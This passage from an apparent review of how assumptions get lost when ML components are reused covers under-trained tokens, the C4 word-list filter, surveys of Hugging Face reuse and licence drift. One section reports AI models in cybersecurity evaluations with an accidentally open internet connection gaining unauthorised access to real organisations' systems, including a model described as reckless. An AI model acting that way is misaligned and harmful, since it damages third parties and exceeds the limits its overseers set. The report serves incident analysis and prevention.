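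Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these traces to search for under-trained tokens in many models. They first looked for vocabulary entries that the tokenizer could never produce from ordinary text. They then used the weights to pick out suspicious tokens, such as those with unusually short embeddings, and prompted the model to repeat them. A token counted as under-trained if the model still gave it a very low probability. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained.

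Models trained from scratch with a large vocabulary taken from elsewhere were among the worst affected. Comparing two open models, GPT-NeoX and OLMo, comes close to a controlled experiment. EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX's vocabulary from the Pile, the same collection of text on which it trained the model, and Land and Bartolo found very few under-trained tokens. OLMo reused that vocabulary with different training data and had many more. The two models differ in other ways too, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if the match between vocabulary and data matters.

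The assumption lost in reuse was that strings common enough to get their own token would also be common in the model's training text. The people who built the vocabulary knew what was in their sample, and the people who trained the model knew, at least roughly, what was in theirs, but nobody was responsible for comparing the two. The model's producer could have found the problem by counting how often each token occurred in the tokenized training text. A downstream user usually can't access that text but can still examine the weights and try the suspicious tokens, as Land and Bartolo did.

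Later work suggests that other vocabularies have the same problem and that other detection methods also find it. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searched ten models from five families for tokens that left the model most uncertain about its next prediction, and found them in every family. A new vocabulary doesn't automatically solve the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary in May 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that only three of the 100 longest Chinese tokens were phrases from everyday conversation. Most of the others came from gambling and pornography spam.

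Under-trained tokens waste part of the vocabulary but are otherwise often harmless, since few people type them. They matter more when someone is looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. An ordinary benchmark would almost never reveal them, because it is made of ordinary text.

### A word list for search suggestions

In 2019 researchers at Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from a month's worth of web pages and used it to train a language model called T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer, Roberts et al., 2020) describes their cleaning rules, one of which deleted every page that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

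The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company, whose engineers had published it on GitHub with a note that the company used it to filter results from its autocomplete and recommendation systems. If the list blocks a harmless word in autocomplete, the search box shows one fewer suggestion and the customer can still type the word, but in C4 the same word removed the whole page it appeared on.

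This change makes long pages especially likely to be removed. If harmless text uses a listed word once in every 10,000 words on average, and the uses are independent, a page of *n* words is kept with probability (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. That is about 96% for a page of 400 words and 67% for one of 4,000.

Dodge, Sap, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the list. The corpus had about 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens without it, and 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens with it. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens each and the surviving ones about 430, which is consistent with length being part of the reason for deletion.

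The researchers took 100,000 of the deleted pages and sorted them into 50 groups by their vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities. The researchers also read samples of the deleted pages and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

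The list also deleted 42% of the pages that a statistical classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, and applying it to web pages assumes that it works there too. Its labels are therefore uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The audit did not measure how the deletions affected models trained on the corpus.

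Shutterstock had publicly stated what the list was for, and the T5 paper named the list and described the rule. The assumption was lost because Shutterstock described a filter for suggestions, while the T5 paper treated the list as a general test of whether a page was fit to read. The T5 researchers found that models trained on uncleaned text performed worse, but they tested all the cleaning rules together, on standard language tasks, so a useful rule could have hidden the damage from a bad one. Reading a few hundred of the deleted pages would have revealed that damage.

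Other developers then used C4 to train models. Meta, for example, drew 15% of the training data for its first LLaMA model from it. A developer who fine-tuned LLaMA was therefore several steps removed from a decision made for a photography company's search box.

### A test network with an open connection

In the most recent case, several competing companies used the same evaluation harness. Irregular, a security company, builds simulated networks in which AI developers measure their models' hacking skills before release. The model has to find hidden information on a fictional company's system. During some of these tests in 2026, the machines were connected to the public internet.

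Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. They involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Anthropic's prompts had wrongly stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, which the company attributed to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

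This time the condition was written in the prompt of every affected run, but nothing made the network match that description. Anthropic wrote that neither company knew about the open connection until late July, and that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Trying to reach a known outside address from one of the test machines might have been enough to reveal it.

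Other details of the tests had also been safe only while the machines were sealed off. A fictional company in one scenario had the same name as a real website. In another, the fictional company's instructions for new staff mentioned a software package that did not exist in the public registry. With the connection open, both details had consequences for real organisations. The designers had little reason to see them as risks.

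Other companies soon reported similar problems. OpenAI (2026) said Irregular had notified it on 29 July of an incident in which its models had also been wrongly told they had no internet access. The target's fictional name again matched a real domain. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Meta's case also involved a fictitious company that shared its name with a real one. Google later confirmed that a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

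Adding up these incidents would not give a reliable total, because models from different companies may have reached the same real website. Irregular confirms in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the matching name affected several customers. It says it normally checks whether an invented name belongs to a real company or site, but that this domain was not widely known and its initial review missed the connection.

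The companies also disagree about how many scenarios were involved. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. Irregular may mean only the scenario with the matching name, which is the main subject of its post. Yet in the same post it attributes most of the problems it found to controls on internet access, and links such access to many incidents at several organisations.

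The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the obscurity of the domain, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the designers choose a name. Irregular proposed to recheck its scenarios continuously, which would directly address only the last.

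The number of scenarios matters because it determines what needed fixing. If the only problem was one scenario's unlucky name, Irregular could change it. If several scenarios ran on machines with an open connection, the fault was in the shared environment, and any customer's test might have been exposed. Anthropic's account, the more specific of the two, supports the second reading. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that the company declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. Irregular said in its post later in August that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment, but Google's case was not yet public at that point.

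"Misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration" also describe different failures. A misunderstanding means that the two sides had different ideas of what they agreed, while a misconfiguration means that someone set up the machines incorrectly, even if both sides agreed on what to do. Anthropic used both words in July, but in August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* referred only to a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, combined the two in November, when he said there was "a misunderstanding due to an error" in setting up the isolation controls, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He also mentioned time pressure, and Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. Irregular now plans a clearer written agreement, which might prevent a misunderstanding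 but not a configuration mistake, whereas testing the connection would catch either.

In a contrasting case from OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests so they could download tools. It listed some off-limits systems but did not explicitly say how the models were allowed to use the open internet, and it named this omission as a possible reason some of them went beyond the test.

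Anthropic's first count missed a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the incident was in a set of transcripts the original search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in this test the model had accidentally made its intended target unreachable and tried eight times to exit the task without success. So the harness also lacked a working way to stop when a task had become impossible. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

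Lahav told Bloomberg that Irregular had solved the problem on the day it happened. The known incidents run from January to July, so that can only mean the day someone noticed the problem. Anthropic wrote that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the activity themselves.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, according to SC Media, it was also blaming "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models. These explanations are compatible, since an open connection gave the models an opportunity and their reasoning affected how they used it. But nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own mistakes or a supplier's.

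Anthropic has therefore engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. The initial term is eight weeks, which the parties can extend, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerned the use of AI in the company's research and was separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR (2026) had also made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of models hacking third parties. METR promised a more detailed update, and Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for it.

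### Reuse that nobody writes up

Unlike most case reports, Anthropic's review gives the total number of runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. These figures measure how often a model did something serious, not how often isolation failed. The isolation assumption was false in every run with an open connection, even if the model finished its task without using it. Neither company has published how many runs had an open connection.

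The other cases have no comparable figure for reuse. The inertial software on Ariane 5 must have depended on many conditions that still held after the move from Ariane 4, but the board investigating the explosion had no reason to count them. People also rarely write up the vocabularies and word lists that cause no trouble. These four failures could have come from eight reuses or 100,000, so they can't be used to estimate how often reuse fails.

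Case reports also leave out failures that go unnoticed. T5 scored well on its tests even though its training data lacked millions of harmless pages, and the organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. To estimate how often reuse goes well, researchers would have to first choose a set of reused components and then find out what happened to each.

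## Interviews, surveys and fieldwork with people who reuse components

Researchers can learn little about ordinary reuse from case reports, so some have asked people how they choose and check components, and others have watched them work. Most of this research is about pretrained models, and much less is about evaluation harnesses and safety filters.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who had published language models on Hugging Face and 95 programmers on GitHub who had used Hugging Face models in their applications. Many of those who published models probably reuse models too, since 60% described themselves as model integrators.

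### Choosing a model

The table shows how many people in each group called a piece of information "critical" when choosing a model.

| Information | Producers | Downstream users |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Name of the base model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Download statistics | 22.0% | 13.9% |
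| Well-known organisation | 9.8% | 12.5% |

Producers were about twice as likely as downstream users to call the base model critical, perhaps because their own releases inherit its faults. Few people in either group called a well-known organisation critical. But 48.0% of producers and 24.2% of users named the organisation's reputation when asked how they verify a base model, so both groups may rely on reputation more than their ratings suggest.

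The survey also asked people to pick their three main worries from a list of risks. Among users, 42.1% picked performance that doesn't match the producer's claims, compared with 32.0% of producers. Incomplete or unclear documentation was a main worry for 31.6% of users and 18.0% of producers. Hidden or undocumented upstream dependencies, the listed risk closest to a lost assumption, were a main worry for 6.3% of users and 16.0% of producers.

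Those last two figures represent eight producers and six users, so the gap would disappear if five producers had answered differently. The other 94% of users also weren't necessarily unconcerned, because everyone had only three choices. A user whose model does badly because of an undocumented upstream condition may notice only that it falls short of its advertised score, and would then probably choose "performance" as the risk.

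### Finding and recording information

Producers and users also disagreed about where information belongs. Most producers (67.5%) put training settings in the README, a text file that introduces the repository, while 42.0% of users expected them in a separate configuration file. Similarly, 65.0% of producers put evaluation results in the README, while 37.7% of users looked for them in the model card. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20 kinds of information, and Ajibode and colleagues conclude that information that seems to be missing is often just in the wrong place.

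Some of this disagreement may only be about terminology. Hugging Face displays a repository's README as its model card, so a producer who answered "README" and a user who answered "model card" could have meant the same page. The difference over training settings is harder to explain this way, because a program can load a configuration file directly, while a person has to find settings in a README and copy them out.

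Only 22.0% of producers said they fully document more than 80% of their models. Time pressure always or often gets in the way, according to 64.1% of respondents, and 38.5% said the same of the technical difficulty of capturing every detail. Secrecy seems to matter less, with 12.8% citing competitive concerns and 10.3% citing proprietary details of the base model.

Collins's laser builders did not know which details mattered, and none of the ten obstacles in the survey covers that problem. A producer in the same position would probably call the documentation complete, so the share of fully documented models could be lower than producers believe.

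Users said they cope with gaps by searching GitHub, papers and community discussions, and by running their own small tests. One user profiles models to find undocumented limits on memory and speed. If the gaps remain, some switch to another model or keep the doubtful one for experiments. One user wrote, "If the uncertainty remains, I avoid using the model for production-like reuse".

Even so, 40% of the users who answered the question found choosing a model easy, and only 8.6% found it hard. Ajibode and colleagues attribute the ease to effective workarounds. Users may instead have found it easy because they skipped the checks. They reported only how hard the choice felt, so their answers don't show how well it turned out.

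### Tracing a model's ancestry

Among those who answered, 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of users said they had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. These percentages fit 12 of 43 producers and 22 of 70 users, which suggests that some people skipped the question. If none of those people had traced a model that far, the shares would fall to 24% and 23%. Either way, the survey is not good evidence that one group traces lineage more often than the other.

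Producers and users both relied mainly on what other people had written. To verify a base model, 60.0% of producers and 40.0% of users consulted tags, model cards and other information on the platform, and many also consulted academic papers. Only 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of users audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. Another 11.6% of users did not verify lineage.

Ajibode and colleagues attribute the low rate of tracing to poor records rather than lack of interest. The obstacles people reported partly support this. Information scattered across several sites was a problem for 54.0% of producers and 42.1% of users, and undocumented base models were a problem for 40.0% of producers and 45.3% of users. But someone with little interest in tracing could also know that the records are poor.

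Legal compliance was a leading reason for tracing in both groups. Someone checking only whether a model can be used commercially can stop after finding the licence, without learning which prompt format or tokenizer the model needs. Users also traced models to learn about biased data and to judge reliability, and tracing for these reasons would be more likely to uncover a technical assumption.

### Who answered

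These figures come from a small share of the people Ajibode and colleagues contacted. They received 50 responses to 697 invitations sent to producers (7.2%) and 95 responses to 1,838 invitations sent to downstream users (5.2%, though the paper reports 5.07%). Nearly half the recipients never opened the message. Among those who did, the response rate was roughly 13% for producers and 10% for users.

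The researchers could contact only people whose email addresses were public. They found addresses for 5,981 of about 90,000 contributors of language models and 20,787 of about 87,000 contributors to applications. They first invited people at random from these lists and then targeted those who had been active in the previous six months. The targeted invitations produced two-thirds of the responses from users but only 30% of those from producers.

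Self-selection could distort the results considerably. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users have traced a model beyond its parent, and 16% of them answer a survey about tracing, compared with 4% of everyone else. Every 1,000 users invited would then yield 16 responses from people who have traced a model and 36 from people who haven't. The response rate would be 5.2%, as in the real survey, but 31% of respondents would report tracing when the true figure was 10%.

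The bias could also go the other way if companies with careful procedures prefer not to discuss them. One user, when asked how they handle a flaw in a parent model, began, "Not willing to reveal trade secrets, sorry."

Ajibode and colleagues point out that 37.9% of all users were neutral about how easy it is to choose a model, which suggests that the survey did not attract only people with extreme experiences. This makes it somewhat less likely that complaints are overrepresented, but respondents with moderate opinions could still be unusually diligent. Comparisons between the two groups are also uncertain, because each received a different mix of random and targeted invitations and so may have drawn different kinds of people. The survey is therefore better evidence that these practices and problems exist than of how common they are.

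### Earlier interviews

Participants in an earlier set of interviews made similar complaints. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, contacted the 50 most prolific contributors with paid accounts and the 50 most prolific with regular accounts. They interviewed the 12 who responded, nine of whom had paid accounts. The paper gives a response rate of 24%, but 12 out of 100 is 12%.

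Ten of the 12 mentioned missing details, for example about datasets, licences or robustness. Nine had found models that did not perform as claimed, and three raised security and privacy risks. Two said they had sometimes followed the published steps with the same model, data and even hardware without getting the published result, much like the scientists who tried to build a laser from written instructions.

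The interviewees described a fairly careful process. They decide whether a pretrained model suits the task, choose an architecture and a model, fine-tune a few candidates, compare the results and deploy the best one. The comparison is a form of revalidation because they run it on their own task. It would reveal a poor fit for the task, but not necessarily failures on unusual inputs missing from their test data.

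Before that comparison, they relied a good deal on trust. Most said they commonly choose models from leading technology companies because "the datasets are carefully cleaned". But careful cleaning can involve its own assumptions. Google filtered its C4 dataset with a word list that removed millions of harmless pages.

Almost all the interviewees also valued popularity, but few people in the 2026 survey called download statistics critical. Practice may have changed in three years, and the questions also differed. Jiang and colleagues asked whether popularity was helpful, while Ajibode and colleagues asked people to rate it alongside size, documentation and other information. Someone could easily find download counts helpful without considering them critical.

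### Someone else's part of the system

Lack of information only partly explains why people leave some questions to others. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews about responsibility for harm with 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most interviewees accepted that harm was possible but thought that dealing with it was the job of somebody else, usually at another point in the supply chain.

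Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work. One engineer, for example, had combined an existing open-source framework with existing models to make benchmarks and demonstrations for machine translation. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because it was somebody else's project. He also did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations, and expected that any engineer working in machine translation would know about the problem.

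His expectation shows how a condition could go unstated even though nobody wants to hide it. He has little reason to write a warning if he thinks the next engineer already knows about the bias, and she has little reason to look for one if she thinks a published benchmark must have passed somebody's checks. This outcome is plausible, but Widder and Nafus heard only his side and did not record it.

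Documentation can also fail because its reader lacks the necessary background. A student who was building software to detect cancer told Widder and Nafus that he did not know how the X-ray machine gathered its images, or even what the machine looked like. They argue that a better description of the dataset would not have solved this, because he was not in a good position to interpret it.

The writer of the documentation may have a similar problem. On one team, a contractor wrote the first model card, and a contractor who did not train the model can include only what the team thinks to mention. Other interviewees saw documentation as a chore to finish before a release. This low status may also help explain the time pressure that producers reported in the 2026 survey, since people tend to find time for work that their employers value.

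Some interviewees did look beyond their own part. One inspected the videos for a project that a client called "object tracking" and realised it would monitor garment workers during 15-hour shifts, including when they took a break. She may have been the only person on her team who looked at the data. Another interviewee's team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people.

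It is uncertain how far these findings apply to technical assumptions. An engineer who leaves bias to the next person may still check the tokenizer carefully, because a wrong one would spoil their own results. But Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, gives a reason to expect the same problem, arguing that modularity divides up the knowledge people would need to examine the components they receive or how others use what they make. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that poor records along the chain make it hard to find where a failure began or who could fix it.

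### What researchers observed

Surveys and interviews can't show whether people check as carefully as they claim. Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, spent two years studying how four groups in an investment bank used analytical software. All four had ways to confirm that an analysis was trustworthy, but these did not necessarily involve understanding the software's calculations.

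The difference depended on how the groups divided the work. In some groups, junior bankers ran the software and assembled the analysis, while only senior bankers interpreted it. Both ranks routinely took the algorithms for granted. In the other groups, junior bankers helped interpret the results and senior bankers questioned their reasoning and choices. These bankers were aware of the algorithms and understood how they might affect an analysis.

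This makes it harder to interpret survey answers from people who say they "test" a model, because they may check that its output looks right without asking what the output depends on. It also suggests that a company could lose track of an assumption if one team runs a component and another interprets the results. But the four groups were all in one bank and may have differed in other ways, and their software was not necessarily a pretrained model.

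Engdahl (2024), in *Wuthering Weights*, studied people as they adapted openly available vision models to new settings. Two of his cases involve YOLO, a model that finds objects in pictures and draws boxes around them. In both cases, the model had been trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs.

One case comes from an interview with a researcher at an American university, whom Engdahl calls Maria. Her group wanted to estimate the emissions of passing cars by using dashboard cameras to recognise their make and model. They collected and labelled pictures for 4,900 categories of car, added a quantized component to make the system faster, and set the system to ignore anything more than 15 metres away. Engdahl describes this limit as relatively arbitrary, and Maria justified it by the system's intended use.

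Adapting a component can add assumptions as well as lose them. Anyone who moved Maria's system to a camera above a motorway would need to know about the 15-metre limit. The group also had problems that had little to do with accuracy. It could not run the model on the dashcam as planned, and it struggled to persuade people to install the equipment in their cars.

Engdahl observed part of the other case at a meeting in Scandinavia. A biologist he calls John had retrained YOLO to recognise the eggs, chicks and adults of a bird species that COCO did not cover. John also wanted to follow individual birds to learn how long they left their chicks alone. A Google text-recognition tool read the numbers on the birds' leg rings, and a tracking program attached a number to each bird in the video. But when the birds huddled together, as they did when another species attacked, the program gave some of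 them the wrong numbers.

The computer scientists at the meeting suggested different text-recognition software, training on difficult examples and a method for estimating human poses, but none of these seemed to fit the problem. John mentioned that infrared images showed the birds' feet warming when they came back from fishing, and someone realised that warm feet could distinguish a new arrival from the bird whose number it was taking. Thermal cameras are expensive, so the group agreed to try heat detection at one station and use its data to help the other cameras. Nobody had tested the idea yet, so the meeting is better evidence of how people find an assumption than of how to fix one.

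The tracking program worked only while the birds kept far enough apart. Its makers could hardly have warned John about seabirds under attack. If a survey had asked him about missing documentation, he might not have described the problem that way. He noticed it because he watched the output and knew the birds. The possible solution combined his knowledge of the birds' feet with the other researchers' knowledge of tracking.

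Engdahl's doctoral dissertation, *Pixels and Weights* (2025), acknowledges that what people say they do can differ from what they actually do. He therefore asked interviewees to show him their work and compared some of their accounts with project documents. He studied only labs that he chose and that gave him access, so his cases can't show how often adaptation succeeds.

Engdahl also argues that researchers with recognised positions find it easier to get help when an adaptation goes wrong. John could consult a roomful of specialists, and outside scientists had helped label his pictures at a hackathon. Other people can download the same model, but many would have to work out the problem with the huddling birds on their own.

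## Records of reuse in public repositories

People may forget or misreport how they chose a model, but their published code usually contains the model's name, and the code's version history shows whether they later switched models. Researchers have used these records to study reuse in open-source software. They have also read the issues people report to these projects and compared the pages of related models on Hugging Face.

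### Model names in the code

Yasmin and colleagues sampled 650 popular projects from a collection of 28,575 GitHub repositories that use pretrained models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub. They kept the 401 projects in which a pretrained model did part of the core work, then searched each project's source code, settings files and README for the models' names.

Of the projects studied, 236 (58.9%) named their pretrained models only in the source code, 80 named some of them in a README or settings file, and 85 (21.2%) named all of them there. Software projects usually list their libraries in one file, which a program can read to install them or check them for known faults. For most of these projects, someone has to read the code to find out which models they use.

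Developers named every model outside the code in 13.5% of projects with several models, compared with 29.5% of projects with one model. Those working with several models weren't necessarily less careful, since they had more names to record, and they named at least one in about half of their projects.

A model's name may not be enough to identify the weights a project runs. The producer can upload new weights under the same name, and a project that doesn't specify a version will often get the current one. Only 47 of the 401 projects (12%) specified a version. Some producers never replace released weights, though, so the risk of an unnoticed update is smaller than that figure might suggest.

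In 149 projects, developers could swap one model for another without changing the surrounding code. UMR, for example, lets its user choose among four networks to judge how similar two pictures look. The networks' scores may not be on the same scale, so a cut-off chosen for one network could be wrong for another.

Some projects also used one model to check another. In the 200 projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined for interactions between models, about 9% of the interactions were evaluations, in which one model helped measure the quality of another's output. In another 4%, one model filtered or refined another's output, as the safety checker does in some Stable Diffusion image generators. These percentages don't measure how thoroughly developers tested their models.

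A missing name, like an empty field in a model card, doesn't prove that the developers know little about the model. The gap may cause trouble only for whoever takes over the project.

### Changes from one release to the next

Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied how the pretrained models in a project change over time. They extracted the model names from the code of each release (a numbered version published for users) and compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 projects.

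Models changed in 14.4% of the pairs, while ordinary libraries changed in 38.1%. Of the 1,426 individual model changes, 88.6% added a model, 8.3% removed one and only 3.1% replaced one model with another.

The comparison with libraries probably exaggerates the difference, because version updates made up 38.9% of library changes but the researchers could hardly detect them for models. Only 86 of the 539 models had names that indicated a version, and few projects specified one in the code. Models still changed more slowly when the researchers compared only additions. Among the lines of development that had any, the median was one model addition every 3.75 releases and one library addition every two.

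The researchers counted an addition whenever a model's name appeared in more places than before, so a second use of BERT in the same program counted as one. Developers could easily fail to recognize this as reuse, even if the second task differs from the first.

Projects also tend to keep old models. Developers removed a model in 8.2% of the lines of development, but a library in 35.5%. Where the number of models grew, it typically doubled. A mature project may therefore contain several models chosen for different reasons by different people, some of whom may have left.

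The researchers looked for those reasons in release notes, discussions and commit messages (the short notes developers attach to code changes). They found some mention of 37.9% of the model changes and a reason for 23.0%.

| Change to a model | Mentioned | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 38.6% | 22.5% |
| Removal | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Replacement | 75.0% | 65.9% |

The low figure for removals is a concern because if a developer removes a model that failed on some kind of input and doesn't say so, a colleague may later add it back. The reasons that developers did record were mostly in places meant for other developers. Only 17.0% of the documents that mentioned a model change were release notes, where users of the software would be likely to look.

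Developers mentioned 66.7% of 420 sampled library changes, a higher share than for model changes, but explained only 14.3%. The overall figures for libraries are a little misleading because the researchers deliberately included many replacements, which are rare in practice. However, library changes were still better documented than model changes within each type of change.

Developers gave reasons for 328 model changes. They made 120 to add new functions and 107 because they lacked adequate ways to test or evaluate models. One project, for instance, added models to test how its code split text in nine African languages. A single explanation can cover many additions, so the count of changes makes testing look like a more common motive than it was. There were 42 explanations about testing and 84 about new functions.

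Adding models to a test suite does not always give better evidence about the model that users will run, because some developers choose small models, or models with random weights, so that their automatic tests finish quickly. PrunaAI replaced a speech model with a tiny version with random weights for this reason. Such a test can catch a crash or an output of the wrong size, but it gives no evidence that the full model transcribes speech correctly.

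These projects were unusually well maintained. An initial search found 239,586 repositories that might use pretrained models, and filters for popularity, recent activity and regular releases removed nearly all of them. The records in a typical public repository are probably worse. The method also missed models that developers name only in a settings file or choose when they start the program.

Private company systems were absent, and public repositories can't show whether companies more often require written approval for every new model or keep no record at all.

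### Problems that people report

Most public software projects have a list of "issues", where anyone can report a bug, ask a question or request a feature. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *From Release to Adoption*, classified 8,373 issues from 31 projects that reuse pretrained models. They found that 840 concerned the models, and identified 915 separate problems in those 840 issues.

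| Kind of problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Using the model | 178 |
| Performance and output quality | 172 |
| Software environment | 118 |
| Guidance and documentation | 115 |
| Hardware and computing resources | 115 |
| Model files and settings | 111 |
| Requests for new functions | 106 |

The largest group within these categories was poor output, with 106 problems. Input and output problems came next, with 93, and included data of the wrong type or shape and inconsistently encoded text. People are likely to notice data of the wrong shape quickly because it often stops the program. Poor output is easy to spot when a picture is blank or distorted, but not when a classifier's scores are slightly wrong.

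The researchers sorted problems by what people reported, not by cause. A distorted image might result from a lost assumption, an ordinary programming mistake or a model that was never good at the task, so the counts don't show how many of the 915 problems involved lost assumptions. The counts also depend heavily on a few projects, one of which supplied 239 of the 840 issues.

Some people asked these projects for a model's original training settings or scripts. The projects were reusing models, so their developers may not have had them either.

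Problems with models may take longer to resolve than other problems. The researchers compared 401 closed issues about models with 401 other closed issues from the same projects. The model issues took an average of 40 days to close, and the others took 26. The slowest model issue took 1,260 days, but without the slowest issue in each group, the averages would still be about 37 and 25 days.

The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The p-value was 0.047, just below the usual limit of 0.05, and the test was one-sided, checking only whether model issues took longer to close. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. The comparison also left out issues that were still open. In addition, an issue can take a long time to close because nobody is working on it.

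The differences in fix time among kinds of model problem were clearer (p < 0.001). Problems with performance and output quality took 79 days to fix on average, those with training and evaluation took 202, and hardware problems took the least time. If lost assumptions often show up as poor output, they may be among the problems that take longest to fix.

### Licences and documentation from parent to child

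A model's page on Hugging Face can name the model it was derived from. Laufer and colleagues used these entries to build family trees, a few of which were nearly 40 generations deep. But Longpre and colleagues found that only 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. The trees and the comparisons below rely on what people declared, so they omit any derived model whose maker did not name its source.

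A producer may use a licence to state what a model is not for. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, restricts the production of sexually explicit content. It also requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that they differed in 15.0%. The changes were usually from restrictive licences to more permissive ones. Gemma's licence was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard open-source licences without such restrictions. Someone who reads only the child's page could then unknowingly build something the parent's producer had prohibited.

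Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. But some developers may choose the licence they always use without reading the parent model's licence. The records show that the licence field changed, but not why.

Longpre and colleagues found that licences allowing open use cover a declining share of downloads, and that licences with acceptable-use policies are mostly replacing them. Producers may therefore be writing more conditions into their licences while some people who adapt their models leave those conditions out.

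In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt and colleagues examined licence drift, the change in licence terms as a component moves from one party to the next. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models and linked them to the software that uses them. To find that software, they started with 9,112 models that had more than 20 "likes" and confirmed that GitHub projects used 6,999 open-source models.

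An audit of this size is feasible because Hugging Face has a standard field for the licence, and a program can compare two licence names much more easily than two paragraphs about intended use. Licence drift is therefore one of the easiest losses to measure, but it is only a rough guide to the others, since a child model can keep its parent's licence and still need a different prompt template.

The languages listed for a model also change between base models and their descendants. Laufer and colleagues found that base models with large families tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, usually including English. Fine-tuning on English text may have weakened the descendants' other languages. Alternatively, the descendants' developers may have been more cautious than the base models' developers and listed only the languages they had tested.

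Documentation also gets shorter. On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models have a card with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A training program can accurately record a learning rate on such a card, but not the developer's reason for wanting the model.

This difference in length may have causes other than deleted information. Large companies produce many of the models that others adapt, and they have more staff to write cards. A popular parent's long card may also count once for every child. A child's card can be short because it links to the parent's, which is a sensible way to avoid repetition if readers follow the link.

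### An illustrative chain of descent

The chain below is hypothetical. Its shape is loosely based on IBM's Granite family, in which only two of the eighteen models derived directly from the base model had further models derived from them. Both were fine-tuned versions.

Suppose a company releases a chat model, and a small firm fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions about electrical appliances. The firm labels each turn in its training conversations with a plain word for the speaker, instead of the special markers the base model was trained with. Another developer then compresses the fine-tuned model to 4 bits to run on a laptop. The three models' repository pages might contain the following.

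| Page | Training data | Prompt template | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Web text and code in twelve languages | Complete, with an example | General conversation, but not safety advice |
| Fine-tuned child | "Customer conversations" | None | "More information needed" |
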